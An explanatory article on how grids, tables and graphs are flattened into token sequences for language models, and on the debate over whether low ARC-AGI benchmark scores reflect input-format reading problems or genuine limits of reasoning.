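# When the way input is written as text, not reasoning, limits what AI models score

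## How grids, tables and graphs become text for a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of small text units, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Unlike prose, much of what people give to models is not already a sequence. A spreadsheet has rows and columns, a maze has walls in two dimensions, and a road network has no first or last element. Before a language model can process any of these, someone has to write it out as a single line of text, a step computer scientists call serialization. The input format is the layout they choose, such as rows, columns, a list of connections, or an image cut into pieces.

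Several prominent tests of machine reasoning consist of coloured grids, and people cite the scores as evidence of how well models reason. If writing a grid as a line of text makes it hard for a model to read, a low score may reflect poor reading, poor reasoning, or both.

### Tokens, attention and position

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. Most tokenizers use schemes such as byte pair encoding, which give frequent strings their own tokens and split rare strings into pieces. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out that these schemes are designed to compress text and ignore what numerals mean. Each token has an ID number. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that the network converts this ID into an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. The model therefore never receives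 the shapes of the characters. For example, "8" has one ID and "86" may have another, and nothing in the two IDs shows that "86" contains an "8".

Information moves between tokens through attention. The network computes a query vector for the token at position n, and a key vector and a value vector for each token up to and including n. The weight that position n places on position m is proportional to exp(q_n · k_m), where q_n · k_m is the dot product of the query and the key. The weights add up to one, and the weighted sum of the values feeds into the new vector for position n. A model repeats this over many layers. Any token can therefore draw on any earlier one in a single step, however far back it is, if the network has learned to weight it appropriately.

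Without positional information, two zeros from opposite corners of a grid would have identical keys in the first layer. Positional encoding distinguishes them by marking where each token is in the sequence. Some models add a learned vector for each position. Most leading models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), according to *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, which makes the score between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. Both methods number tokens by their place in the sequence, so a token might get position 47 but no separate label for its row or column. Wen and colleagues built an alternative that uses line breaks to assign each token a row number and a column number, but it is a research design that standard language models don't use.

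### An ARC puzzle as a picture and as digits

The main grid test in this debate is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, 3.3 on average, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours, and the median grid is 9 cells high and 10 wide. Researchers now call the original set ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, followed in March 2025. A year later, the ARC Prize Foundation replaced the still grids with small interactive games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The game frames measure 64 by 64 cells, in 16 colours.

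ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a toy puzzle small enough to print whole. Here it is as a picture:

```
Example 1    🟦⬛   →   🟦🟦
             ⬛⬛       🟦🟦

Example 2    ⬛⬛   →   🟨🟨
             🟨⬛       🟨🟨

Example 3    ⬛⬛   →   🟪🟪
             🟪⬛       🟪🟪

Test         ⬛⬛   →    ?
             ⬛🟥
```

The rule is to fill the grid with whichever colour is not background, so the answer is a red square. The puzzle file holds no colours, only integers, and which colour goes with which integer is arbitrary. With 0 for black, the same four inputs are:

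```
Example 1    Example 2    Example 3    Test
10           00           00           00
00           40           60           08
```

Even this layout makes the text look more like a grid than it is, because a reader still sees one row above the other. The model's input for the test grid is closer to `0 0 ⏎ 0 8 ⏎`, where ⏎ is a line break, or `[[0, 0], [0, 8]]` in the original file format.

### The arithmetic of flattening

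Take a grid W cells wide and write it out row by row, which programmers call row-major order. Give each cell one token and end each row with one line-break token. Counting rows, columns and positions from zero, the cell in row r and column c then stands at position

r(W + 1) + c.

Its neighbour to the right is 1 token further on. The neighbour below is W + 1 tokens further on, and the two diagonal neighbours below are W and W + 2 away. A small case shows what this does to a shape. Both of these 5 by 5 grids contain a straight bar of five 3s:

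```
00300        00000
00300        00000
00300        33333
00300        00000
00300        00000
```

To a person, the second grid is the first one turned on its side. In the token sequence, the horizontal bar occupies positions 12 through 16, while the vertical bar occupies positions 2, 8, 14, 20 and 26, with five other tokens in each gap.

*Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the same layout formally for grids of any number of dimensions, and states the general result that flattening preserves adjacency along the innermost axis and obscures it along all the others. The effect grows with the grid's width. In a grid 10 cells wide, the ARC median, the cell below is 11 tokens away. In a 30-wide grid it is 31 away, and a solid 3 by 3 block, which a person sees as one object, stretches over 65 tokens, 56 of them outside the block. ARC grids can also differ in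 width within a single puzzle, so no fixed look-back distance finds the cell above in every grid.

Separators lengthen the sequence further. If a separator token follows every cell, with a line break as the separator at the end of each row, horizontal neighbours are 2 tokens apart and vertical neighbours are 2W tokens apart, where W is the number of cells in a row.

| Square grid | Cell below, no separators | Cell below, with separators | Whole grid, no separators | Whole grid, with separators |
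|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 6 tokens | 10 tokens | 30 tokens | 50 tokens |
| 30 × 30 | 31 tokens | 60 tokens | 930 tokens | 1,800 tokens |
| 64 × 64 | 65 tokens | 128 tokens | 4,160 tokens | 8,192 tokens |

Which column applies can depend on the tokenizer as much as on the text. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, wrote grids as digits separated by spaces and matched the layout to each model's tokenizer, so that each cell was exactly one token. On the Claude models measured in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), and also on Qwen2.5, a space before a digit is a separate token, so the same grid would take about twice as many tokens. The larger figures do occur in practice. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, describes related digits 60 tokens apart and answers of up to 1,800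 tokens, the length of a 30 by 30 grid with a separator after every cell.

Writing the grid column by column, in column-major order, instead makes vertical neighbours adjacent and puts horizontal neighbours H + 1 places apart in a grid H cells high. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee used this by giving models a transposed copy of each puzzle, with rows and columns swapped, alongside the original. No ordering removes the problem entirely, because graph theorists have shown that any numbering of the cells in an n by n grid puts some pair of neighbours at least n places apart. Images can have the same problem, since many vision models cut an image into patches and number them row by row. *C^2ROPE* (2026) describes this break in continuity down the columns of an image.

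### When one token stops meaning one cell

Leaving out the separators shortens the line, but the tokenizer may then merge neighbouring cells. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) give the example of a row that reads 8686, which some tokenizers split into "86" and "86". If the puzzle is about swapping the 8s and the 6s, the tokens don't show the swap, because 86 and 68 have unrelated IDs. They attribute the near-zero scores of many earlier models on one text version of ARC to this formatting. They fixed it by feeding in the token IDs directly or by using symbols that the tokenizer would not merge.

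Model families split digits into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations*, PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen give each digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. The Claude token counts in *Watermark Claims Under Test* are consistent with grouping digits in threes from the start of each run. With that grouping, the row 00300 in the 5 by 5 grid above becomes "003" and "00". Moving the 3 one cell to the right gives 00030, which becomes "000" and "30", so the two rows have no tokens in common.

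Numbering the 16 colours of ARC-AGI-3 from 0 to 15 requires two digits for six of them. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that going from 9 to 10 adds a token in Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi, but not in Llama-3. In the first four models, the number of tokens per cell would therefore vary, and the position formula would no longer hold. Letters can also cause problems. In the letter grids of *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), each letter had its own token when the letters were separated by spaces, but without spaces the tokenizer merged them into small chunks. The specialised ARC solver in *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) uses one token per cell and as few delimiters as possible.

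### Tables and graphs

A table raises the same choice between rows and columns, with the added complication of headings. Here is one small table in both orders:

```
By rows                     By columns

Fruit | Origin | Price      Fruit: Apple, Mango, Grape
Apple | Chile | 3           Origin: Chile, India, Italy
Mango | India | 5           Price: 3, 5, 4
Grape | Italy | 4
```

Suppose the question is the price of the mango. In the version by rows, "Mango" and "5" share a line, but "Price" is two lines up, linked to the 5 only because both come third in their lines. In the version by columns, "Price" is right beside its values, but "Mango" is far from them, and finding its price means matching the second fruit to the second price. Matching by position is trivial in the version by rows when there are three columns, but with 64 columns it might mean matching the 37th heading to the 37th value.

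Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* that a drop in accuracy on wide tables does not by itself show that width is the cause, because in the usual row-by-row text each extra column also moves the headings further from their values. Separating the two effects requires a paired format test, in which the experimenter keeps the table, question and answer fixed and changes only how the table is written.

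Graphs, in the mathematical sense of nodes and the edges that connect them, don't even come with rows. Take five nodes and five edges:

```
Edge list                        Neighbour lists

B–D, A–C, D–E, A–B, C–D          A: B, C
                                 B: A, D
                                 C: A, D
                                 D: B, C, E
                                 E: D
```

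The edge list is compact because it gives each connection once, but node D's three edges appear in three different places. The neighbour lists put them on one line but give every connection twice. The writer can also put the five edges in any of 120 orders and write each edge in either direction, so the same graph has 3,840 possible edge lists.

### What a score can hide

These formats preserve all the information in the input, as long as tokens mark where rows or lists end. Without such marks, twelve digits might be a 3 by 4 grid or a 2 by 6 one. In a flattened grid of width W, dividing a token's position, counted from zero, by W + 1 gives its row as the quotient and its column as the remainder. The position of the first line break gives W. A solver that did this reliably would score the same on every layout, but flattening might lower the accuracy of one that didn't.

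One possible answer is that recovering the layout is itself a task, which the model has to perform for every cell it uses. Transformers, the type of network behind these models, can learn to do this. Kazemian and colleagues trained tiny two-layer transformers on flattened grids, and these learned to collect a cell's scattered neighbours almost perfectly, but they were trained only on that task. General-purpose models can make mistakes even when the full text is in front of them. When Wen and colleagues asked leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to copy long strings of two symbols, the models made errors, and made more when the strings were repetitive. A grid that is mostly background zeros also seems to be a repetitive string.

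ARC counts an output grid as correct only if every cell is right, so the score doesn't show where such an error occurred. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides a solution into four steps: take in the examples, infer the rule, take in the test grid, and apply the rule. A failure at the first or third step is a reading error, and a failure at the second or fourth is a reasoning error, but the score is zero in every case. Suppose a model infers every rule correctly and gets each cell right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would produce a perfect 10 by 10 grid about 90 percent of the time, but a perfect 30 by 30 grid only about 41 percent of the time. Someone who saw only the scores might well conclude that the larger puzzles require harder reasoning.

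People rarely face this difficulty, because they look at the picture. Wang and colleagues argue that a human would find the same puzzle far harder with only the digits. Melanie Mitchell, writing as aiguide in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, adds that Chollet regarded ARC as a two-dimensional setting for abstract patterns, not as a visual test. If so, a solver that loses track of the second dimension is missing part of what ARC tests. Bober-Irizar asks whether the trouble with flattened grids is a defect of the benchmark or of the language model.

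## The view that input format holds scores down

Some researchers think that a model can often work out a puzzle's rule but loses track of the grid when it is written as a long line of digits. Bober-Irizar argued for this in December 2024, days after OpenAI announced o3. o3, a reasoning model that worked through a problem at length before answering, solved 366 of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Bober-Irizar suspected that this result, which most people took as a leap in reasoning, came partly from a large increase in the size of grid that a model could handle.

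### Solve rates by grid size

Bober-Irizar measured each puzzle's size by counting the cells, or pixels, in its training grids, which are the examples that show the rule. He then compared solve rates at different sizes. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled above 512 pixels, while o3 could handle perhaps 4,096. The pattern also appeared when he divided each total by the number of examples, so it didn't arise just because some puzzles have more examples.

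Puzzles average 3.3 example pairs, so a total of 512 pixels works out to about 78 cells per grid, or roughly 9 by 9, and 4,096 pixels to roughly 25 by 25. Most ARC puzzles cluster around 1,024 pixels, or roughly 12 by 12. Earlier models therefore began to fail just below the size of a typical puzzle, and o3 well above it. A model that gets past 1,024 pixels can suddenly attempt most of the benchmark, which Bober-Irizar calls a threshold effect.

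To check whether larger puzzles need more reasoning, Bober-Irizar used human solve rates as a measure of difficulty. The rates came from *H-ARC* (2024), for which LeGris, Vong and colleagues recruited 1,729 online workers to attempt the 800 public puzzles. Ten to twelve people tried each puzzle, with three attempts per person. People did about as well on large puzzles as on small ones. o3 did better than the average worker on small puzzles but worse on the largest.

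LeGris and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between output grid size and human success rate on the evaluation set, indistinguishable from zero. On the easier training set, the correlation was −0.16, so larger puzzles were slightly harder for people.

However, the workers saw coloured pictures, and their editing tool let them copy the whole test grid or fill an area with one colour. A large answer therefore took them little extra effort, whereas a model that answers in text has to write every cell. The human data suggest that large puzzles don't have harder rules, but they don't show how well people would do if they saw digits instead of pictures. In *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), an OpenAI employee doubts that most people could solve the text version.

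### The same puzzles at twice the size

Different puzzles differ in more than size, so Bober-Irizar also changed the size of individual puzzles. He duplicated every row and every column, which turns each cell into a 2 by 2 block:

```
Original     Enlarged

030          003300
333          003300
030          333333
             333333
             003300
             003300
```

Without grid lines, a person would see the same cross in the original and enlarged grids. For a model that reads the grid as text, the enlarged version has four times as many cells. With one token per cell, the cell below is 7 tokens away instead of 4. Any puzzle with more than 128 pixels would exceed Bober-Irizar's 512-pixel threshold once enlarged.

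He ran the test on o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, because he had no access to o3 and found o1 too expensive. In his testing, o1-mini had solved 39 puzzles on the first try, but it solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Since it had already found these rules from a few examples, he inferred that on large grids it either failed to understand the task at all or failed to write out the right answer.

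He blames the distance between related digits and the length of the answers. He also cites his earlier work with Banerjee, in which the transposed copies as much as doubled the performance of models such as GPT-4, though he expects a smaller gain for models that reason step by step.

### Two conclusions about o3 and its predecessors

Bober-Irizar concludes that ARC may have understated how well earlier models reasoned, because many of its puzzles were too large for them to handle as text. He adds that ARC may have overstated o3's gain, because o3 was the first model that could handle the size that most ARC puzzles happen to be.

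*Beating ARC the hard way* starts from the same premise but draws nearly the opposite lesson about o3. It argues that the text version removes the visual clues, so solving it is more impressive than solving the puzzle through a visual interface would have been. Both views could be right, because o3 may have become much better at something difficult that is only partly what ARC was meant to measure.

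Practice on ARC puzzles and extra computation could also explain o3's gain. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on a semi-private set of puzzles in December, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in that model's training. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model with less computation and no direct training on ARC, and it scored 53% at its medium setting. The lower score supports the suspicion that the December scores overstated general progress, but practice and computation may have been the cause. Practice on ARC might also be how the model learned to handle large grids, in which case the two explanations overlap.

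### Luck, long answers and unfamiliar sizes

Bober-Irizar enlarged only puzzles that o1-mini had already solved. Some decline was likely even without enlargement, because a model's answers vary between runs and some of the successes were luck. According to a footnote in his essay, ARC Prize had recorded 57 puzzles that o1-mini solved, and when he ran these again at normal size, it solved 39, or 68%. On average, a model is more likely to solve a puzzle again if it has already solved it twice rather than once, so on a third run at normal size, o1-mini should have solved at least 68% of the 39, or about 27. It solved 8 of the enlarged ones, so luck explains only part of the drop.

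The length of the answer is a more serious problem, because enlargement quadruples the output as well as the input. Suppose o1-mini always found the right rule, and its failures at normal size all came from isolated slips in writing, equally likely at every cell. With four times as many cells, its success rate would fall from 39/57 to (39/57)⁴, or about 22%. That is eight or nine of the 39 puzzles, almost exactly what Bober-Irizar found. These assumptions are surely too simple. But slips in reading would give the same figure, so his test can't distinguish a reading problem from a writing problem, even though he blames perception in the title of his essay.

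Models do sometimes make mistakes when writing out a grid. Bober-Irizar saw several cases where o3 clearly had the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) reports that two open models, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, became less accurate towards the right and bottom of a grid as they wrote it out, which suggests that they were losing their place. But LeGris and colleagues found that only 10.3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's incorrect grids had the wrong height or width, compared with 26.5% of people's incorrect answers on the evaluation set.

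Tasks with very short answers give better evidence of a reading problem, because models have little chance to make mistakes in writing the answer. In one task from *Stuck in the Matrix*, a model had to find an X in a text grid and name the quadrant it was in. On the largest grids, which were 300 by 300, accuracy fell to 20–30% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, about the same as guessing, and to around 60% for two versions of Claude 3.7. The models usually named the quadrant that matched where they thought the X was, but they had misread its position. These grids had a hundred times as many cells as the largest ARC grid, so the result doesn't show how much reading errors matter at ARC's sizes.

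Models can also do worse on larger grids when the input is an image. In *OddGridBench* (2026), models had to give the row and column of the one object that differed from the rest. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 35.5% on small grids to 15.8% on large ones. Larger grids contain more distracting objects, but flattened text can't have caused the decline because the grids were shown as images.

Larger grids can sharply lower a model's score even when the puzzle's rule stays the same. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) separated size from rule difficulty by using programs that generate many puzzles with the same rule at different sizes. They trained small models on grids of up to 15 by 15 and tested them on grids larger than 16 by 16. Qwen3-1.7B scored 68.5% on small grids and 24.3% on large ones.

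But when they trained the same model on large grids, still flattened into text, it scored 65% on large grids. Much of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar sizes, which the model could learn to handle from text. Even an image model that keeps track of rows and columns has to learn to handle different sizes. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) gained 6.2 points by training such a model on grids enlarged much as Bober-Irizar enlarged his. o1-mini may have failed on the enlarged puzzles partly because it had rarely seen objects drawn at double size.

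Nishat and colleagues also compared two ways of answering. Qwen3-1.7B solved 44.3% of puzzles by writing the output grid and 52.3% by writing a program that produced it. A second model solved 33.7% with grids and 59.0% with programs. A program doesn't get longer as the grid grows, so these results fit the idea that long answers lower scores. But writing a program is a different task from writing a grid and may suit some rules better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer length.

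Finally, o1-mini is an old model. In *PotARCin* (2026), the proprietary models produce the right grid for 84–89% of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, which they could hardly do if they still failed above 512 pixels. Bober-Irizar would have predicted roughly this result once models could handle larger grids, so it doesn't refute his account of the earlier models. But an overall score doesn't show whether enlarging the puzzles would still hurt current models' performance.

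### Text, images or the model itself

Others who hold this view disagree about the cause. Xu (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, blamed flattened text before Bober-Irizar did. GPT-4 recognised objects better when their cells were consecutive in the text, and it did better on puzzles with only one row. Giving it a list of objects from a separate program nearly doubled its performance on ARC. This is strong evidence that presentation matters, although the list also gives away part of the solution, because deciding what counts as an object is often part of the puzzle.

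Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one of the interactive games in ARC-AGI-3. Given the board as a 64 by 64 grid of integers, the model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. Given a picture of the same board, it finished in 12 to 24. Banwait concludes that perception, not planning, is the main obstacle in these games, but the comparison rests on a single trial.

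Showing a model a picture instead of text can lower its score on static puzzles, which suggests that flattened text isn't the whole problem. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested the released version of o3 on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same style. It solved 77.1% of them as text and 5.6% as images. People who saw the images solved 73%.

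Researchers who blame image encoding explain this by arguing that models read pictures badly too. Wang and colleagues separated describing a puzzle from solving it, and attributed about 80% of the failures they inspected to perception errors. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) asked three leading models to copy 15 by 15 grids from images. The filled cells were # symbols in some images and black squares in others. Levental scored the models on F1, which penalises both missed and invented cells. Claude Opus scored 83% with symbols and 30% with squares, and ChatGPT 5.2 scored 84% and 39%. These models seem to locate printed characters much better than plain shapes, even when both are shown in images.

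In *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) argue that text hides vertical relations, while images keep the layout but can blur single cells when the cells don't line up with the image patches. In one of their examples, a model placed a green cell one column too far to the right when each row was an unbroken string of digits, but placed it correctly when spaces separated the digits.

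A third group attributes the problem to the model's architecture. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a standard image transformer solved only 18% of test cases after a million training examples per puzzle, and 66% once two-dimensional positions and markers for the edges of the grid were added. On this view, changing the input format is not enough if the model has no built-in way to represent rows and columns. But the two-dimensional positions may account for little of that gain. When Hu and colleagues replaced two-dimensional positions with one-dimensional ones in their image model, its score fell only from 54.5% to 51.0%, although it still received the grid in 2 by 2 patches.

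## The view that the failures show real limits of reasoning

Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation don't accept an awkward input format as an excuse for a low score. *ARC-AGI-3* describes general intelligence as the ability to handle problems a system was not specifically designed or trained for. A system with that ability would handle an unfamiliar format much as it handles an unfamiliar rule. On this view, a model that fails until someone rewrites the grid lacks generality, whatever the reason for the failure.

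The foundation built its official test around this idea. At launch, a model received the frames of each game and a short prompt with little more than an instruction to win the game it was playing. The model had no harness, the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its history and passes on its actions. The foundation points out that people solve the games the first time they see them, without training or tools. In a Hacker News discussion of *ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet added that if a general system needs a harness, it can make its own.

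A model that can program can easily turn rows of digits back into a grid. *Beating ARC the hard way* lists the steps for solving a puzzle from a command line, starting with parsing the file and printing the grids in a readable form. The step it calls really tricky is a later one, finding an algorithm that reproduces the pattern. But a model without tools can only redraw the grid as more text, which it has to read in the same way as before.

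Chollet's argument is about what a low score means, whatever its cause. He would still be right that a model isn't general if it reasoned well but read its input badly. The foundation also cares about the cause, because it intends the games to test reasoning rather than perception. It therefore also makes the empirical claim that frame perception and the format of the API that delivers the frames "are not limiting factors" for leading models.

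### The evidence from TR87 and BP35

The evidence for this claim comes from two games. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation argues that the interface can't have been the obstacle, because the model solved TR87 through that interface once it had the right handcrafted strategy.

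The harness supplied strategy, but it also changed how the model could read the game, so that conclusion does not follow. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the Duke harness let the model run any Python code to retrieve and transform information from its history. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* likewise describes the Duke agent as using "search and Python scripting over game logs". Once a program has loaded a frame into an array, it can find the cell below row r, column c at row r + 1, column c, despite the 65-token gap between the two cells in the flattened text.

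The Duke team evidently worried about reading errors. Its later harness, described in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), instructs the model to parse boards with code because reading them from the prompt "can introduce precision errors". With this harness, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read the log and 38.3% when it could also search the log and run Python. The models also used Python to simulate games and plan routes, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of reading errors. But the TR87 result doesn't rule out reading errors, because it shows only that the text contains what a solver needs and that a model with code can extract it.

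BP35 is better evidence for a limit of reasoning, because the model had the same code tools there and still made no progress. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a similar failure with a different harness, which averaged 36.08% over the public games but scored 0.22% on BP35. The games have six to ten levels, and later levels count for more, but 0.22% is still well below the 1.8% earned by finishing only the first level of a ten-level game at the human baseline's pace. If the model did load the board into code, something other than reading the board stopped it, perhaps poor exploration or a wrong idea of the goal.

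Code tools didn't guarantee success across the other games either. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent, to the games and gave it memory and code execution, but it scored only 5.2%. By July 2026, an agent called Tycho had scored 100% on the public set, which includes BP35, so the obstacle in that game, whatever it was, didn't last.

The foundation also concludes from the two games that gains from a harness don't carry over to games its designers haven't seen. BP35 fits this, but TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had built the harness for, so the 97.1% on it is a gain that did carry over.

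### Correct reading followed by failure

Some models fail after they have identified what is on the board. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives examples from the models' written reasoning. In the game KA59, GPT-5.5 correctly recognised two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but it never committed to that interpretation. In AR25, it identified the game's main mirror effect, then got sidetracked by comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus 4.7 had the opposite problem in CN04, where it committed to a false theory about progress and a timer and spent its opening moves clicking based on that theory.

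These failures look like reasoning errors, but a model can detect that there are two outlines and still get their exact positions wrong. A few examples also don't show how common such failures are.

*Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested reading and solving separately on static grids. The researchers built 100 puzzles in which a shape moves a few steps in one direction, and asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about the test grids. GPT-4o gave the size correctly every time and the positions of the shape's corners 91% of the time, but it solved only 13% of the puzzles.

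When Wu and colleagues described the same grids in sentences with coordinates, GPT-4o's score rose to 53%, so this is not as clear a case of good reading and poor reasoning as it seems. The model could recover the positions when asked, but it did much better when the prompt stated them. A model that passes a reading test may still not use what it can read when it looks for a rule. However, on puzzles about filling the inside of a closed shape, the sentences lowered the score from 96% to 72%.

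Wu and colleagues also argue that models are bad at combining skills, because GPT-4o solved only 2% of puzzles that required both moving and copying. But it solved 13% of the moving puzzles and 15% of the copying ones. It would therefore solve about 2% of the combined puzzles if the two kinds of failure were independent and combining the skills added no difficulty.

### Right answers from unintended rules

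A correct answer can also come from weak reasoning, if the rule behind it happens to work only on the puzzle at hand. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, the paper on the ConceptARC experiment in which o3 did far better with text than with images. They asked the models to state their rule in words along with each output grid. The 480 puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside or top and bottom.

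Members of the team then rated the rules by hand, with at least two of them agreeing on each rating. They called a rule intended if it captured the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the examples but missed the concept, and incorrect if it didn't fit the examples. They rated people's rules in the same way, using data from an earlier study. The models in this comparison could run Python.

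| Solver | Puzzles solved | Share of correct answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 19% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 31% |
| People, images | 73% | 8% |

In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out an object that lies on a patterned background, which is roughly the rule a person wrote. o3's rule was to find the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column, then cut out the smallest rectangle that contained it. This fits all three examples, but it would fail if the object touched the top or left edge.

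Some shortcuts exist only because the puzzles are written as digits. Green is written as 3 and red as 2, for example, so a model can base a rule on green having the larger number, which no one could do from a picture. Writing a grid as text can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

o3 tended to phrase its rules in terms of colours and single cells rather than objects, as one would expect if text caused most of these shortcuts, because a solver that reads only text never sees a shape. But the share of shortcuts was about the same when o3 worked from images. That comparison is fairly weak, because o3 solved far fewer puzzles from images and often used computer vision software, which may have turned the picture back into numbers.

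The images also produced the reverse problem, with o3's score greatly understating how often it had found the right idea. Without tools, it solved only 5.6% of the image puzzles but stated the intended rule for about 30% of them.

The gap between o3 and people is large enough to take seriously, though the human figure is uncertain. The team couldn't rate about a fifth of the rules behind people's correct answers, and leaving those out raises the human share from 8% to 10%. A model's stated rule may also differ from how it found the answer.

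It is also debatable whether using an unintended rule that fits every example is a failure of reasoning, since the puzzle's logic doesn't exclude it. People avoid such rules because they expect the world to consist of objects. Chollet designed ARC around this and a few similar expectations, which he calls core knowledge, so by his standard a solver without this knowledge is missing something important.

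### More cells may mean more steps

Even a model that reads every digit correctly could fail on a large grid, because a larger grid may take more steps to solve. Following a line cell by cell across 30 cells, for example, takes twice as many steps as following it across 15. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it produces the next token. To carry out more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, a method called chain of thought.

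Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared how accurately three small open models answered the same questions with and without written steps. For most question sets, direct answers could be no longer than 32 tokens. Writing out the steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of maths problems, but by at most 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly require knowledge. Direct answers became less accurate as questions required more steps, while accuracy with written steps stayed roughly level.

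The theory behind the study is much less useful in practice. It comes from a 2024 proof by Chen, Peng and Wu that a transformer with L layers can't apply L functions in sequence in a single pass if its input is long enough. Kurtulush calculates that for the smallest model in the study, "long enough" means more than 10^(10^34) tokens. The study's support for this view therefore comes from its measurements, none of which involved grids. One of its question sets, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions and is unrelated to Chollet's puzzles.

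The number of steps required might explain why o1-mini failed on Bober-Irizar's enlarged puzzles. Bober-Irizar himself says that larger grids require reasoning over longer contexts. But o1-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the limit on what a model can compute in a single pass should matter less.

The number of steps also depends on how the solver represents the grid. A solver that recognizes that every cell has become a 2 by 2 block could shrink the grid, solve the original puzzle and enlarge the answer, while one that works cell by cell would have four times as many cells to process. Poor reading of the grid can therefore add reasoning steps, so it is hard to separate the two explanations by changing only the grid's size.

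The ConceptARC results fit the idea that steps matter for text. When Beger and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, without tools, o4-mini's score on text rose from 52.1% to 70.8% and o3's from 68.3% to 77.1%. On images, o3's score fell from 6.7% to 5.6%, so a shortage of steps probably wasn't its main problem there. But a model can also use extra steps to reread the grid, which would reduce reading errors.

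The order in which a model writes its answer can affect how well it does. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o add a mirror image to either the left or the right of a small grid. It succeeded 28% of the time on the right and 13% on the left, where it had to write the reflection before the original. The test grids were the same in both cases, so trouble reading them can hardly explain the gap.

### Pictures for people, numbers for models

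In the Hacker News discussion of *ARC-AGI-3*, one commenter called eyesight a harness that people get to use and models don't, and suspected that people would also score 0% if they had to work from the raw data. Another compared the test to transcribing speech from 16,000 air-pressure readings a second, without the human ear to sort the sound by frequency first.

Chollet replied jokingly that a fair test might require robots to come to the testing centre and use a keyboard, mouse and screen. He thought this would be several orders of magnitude harder for current AI. Another commenter thought the existing test was fair, because people and models had each received their usual kind of input, and a general system should be able to handle almost any plain-text version of the test.

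The results with images support part of that reply. Wu and colleagues reported that GPT-4o solved 19 of 100 ARC puzzles from text, 16 from text and images together, and 1 from images alone. Giving models of that period the same pictures people see would have lowered their scores, even though the comparison would have looked fairer.

No published experiment seems to have given people the serialized grids, so nobody knows how far human scores would fall. The rules for such an experiment would be hard to settle. People with pencil and paper would redraw the picture, which is roughly what a model does when it loads the grid into code. Without paper, they might fail because they couldn't hold the grid in memory.

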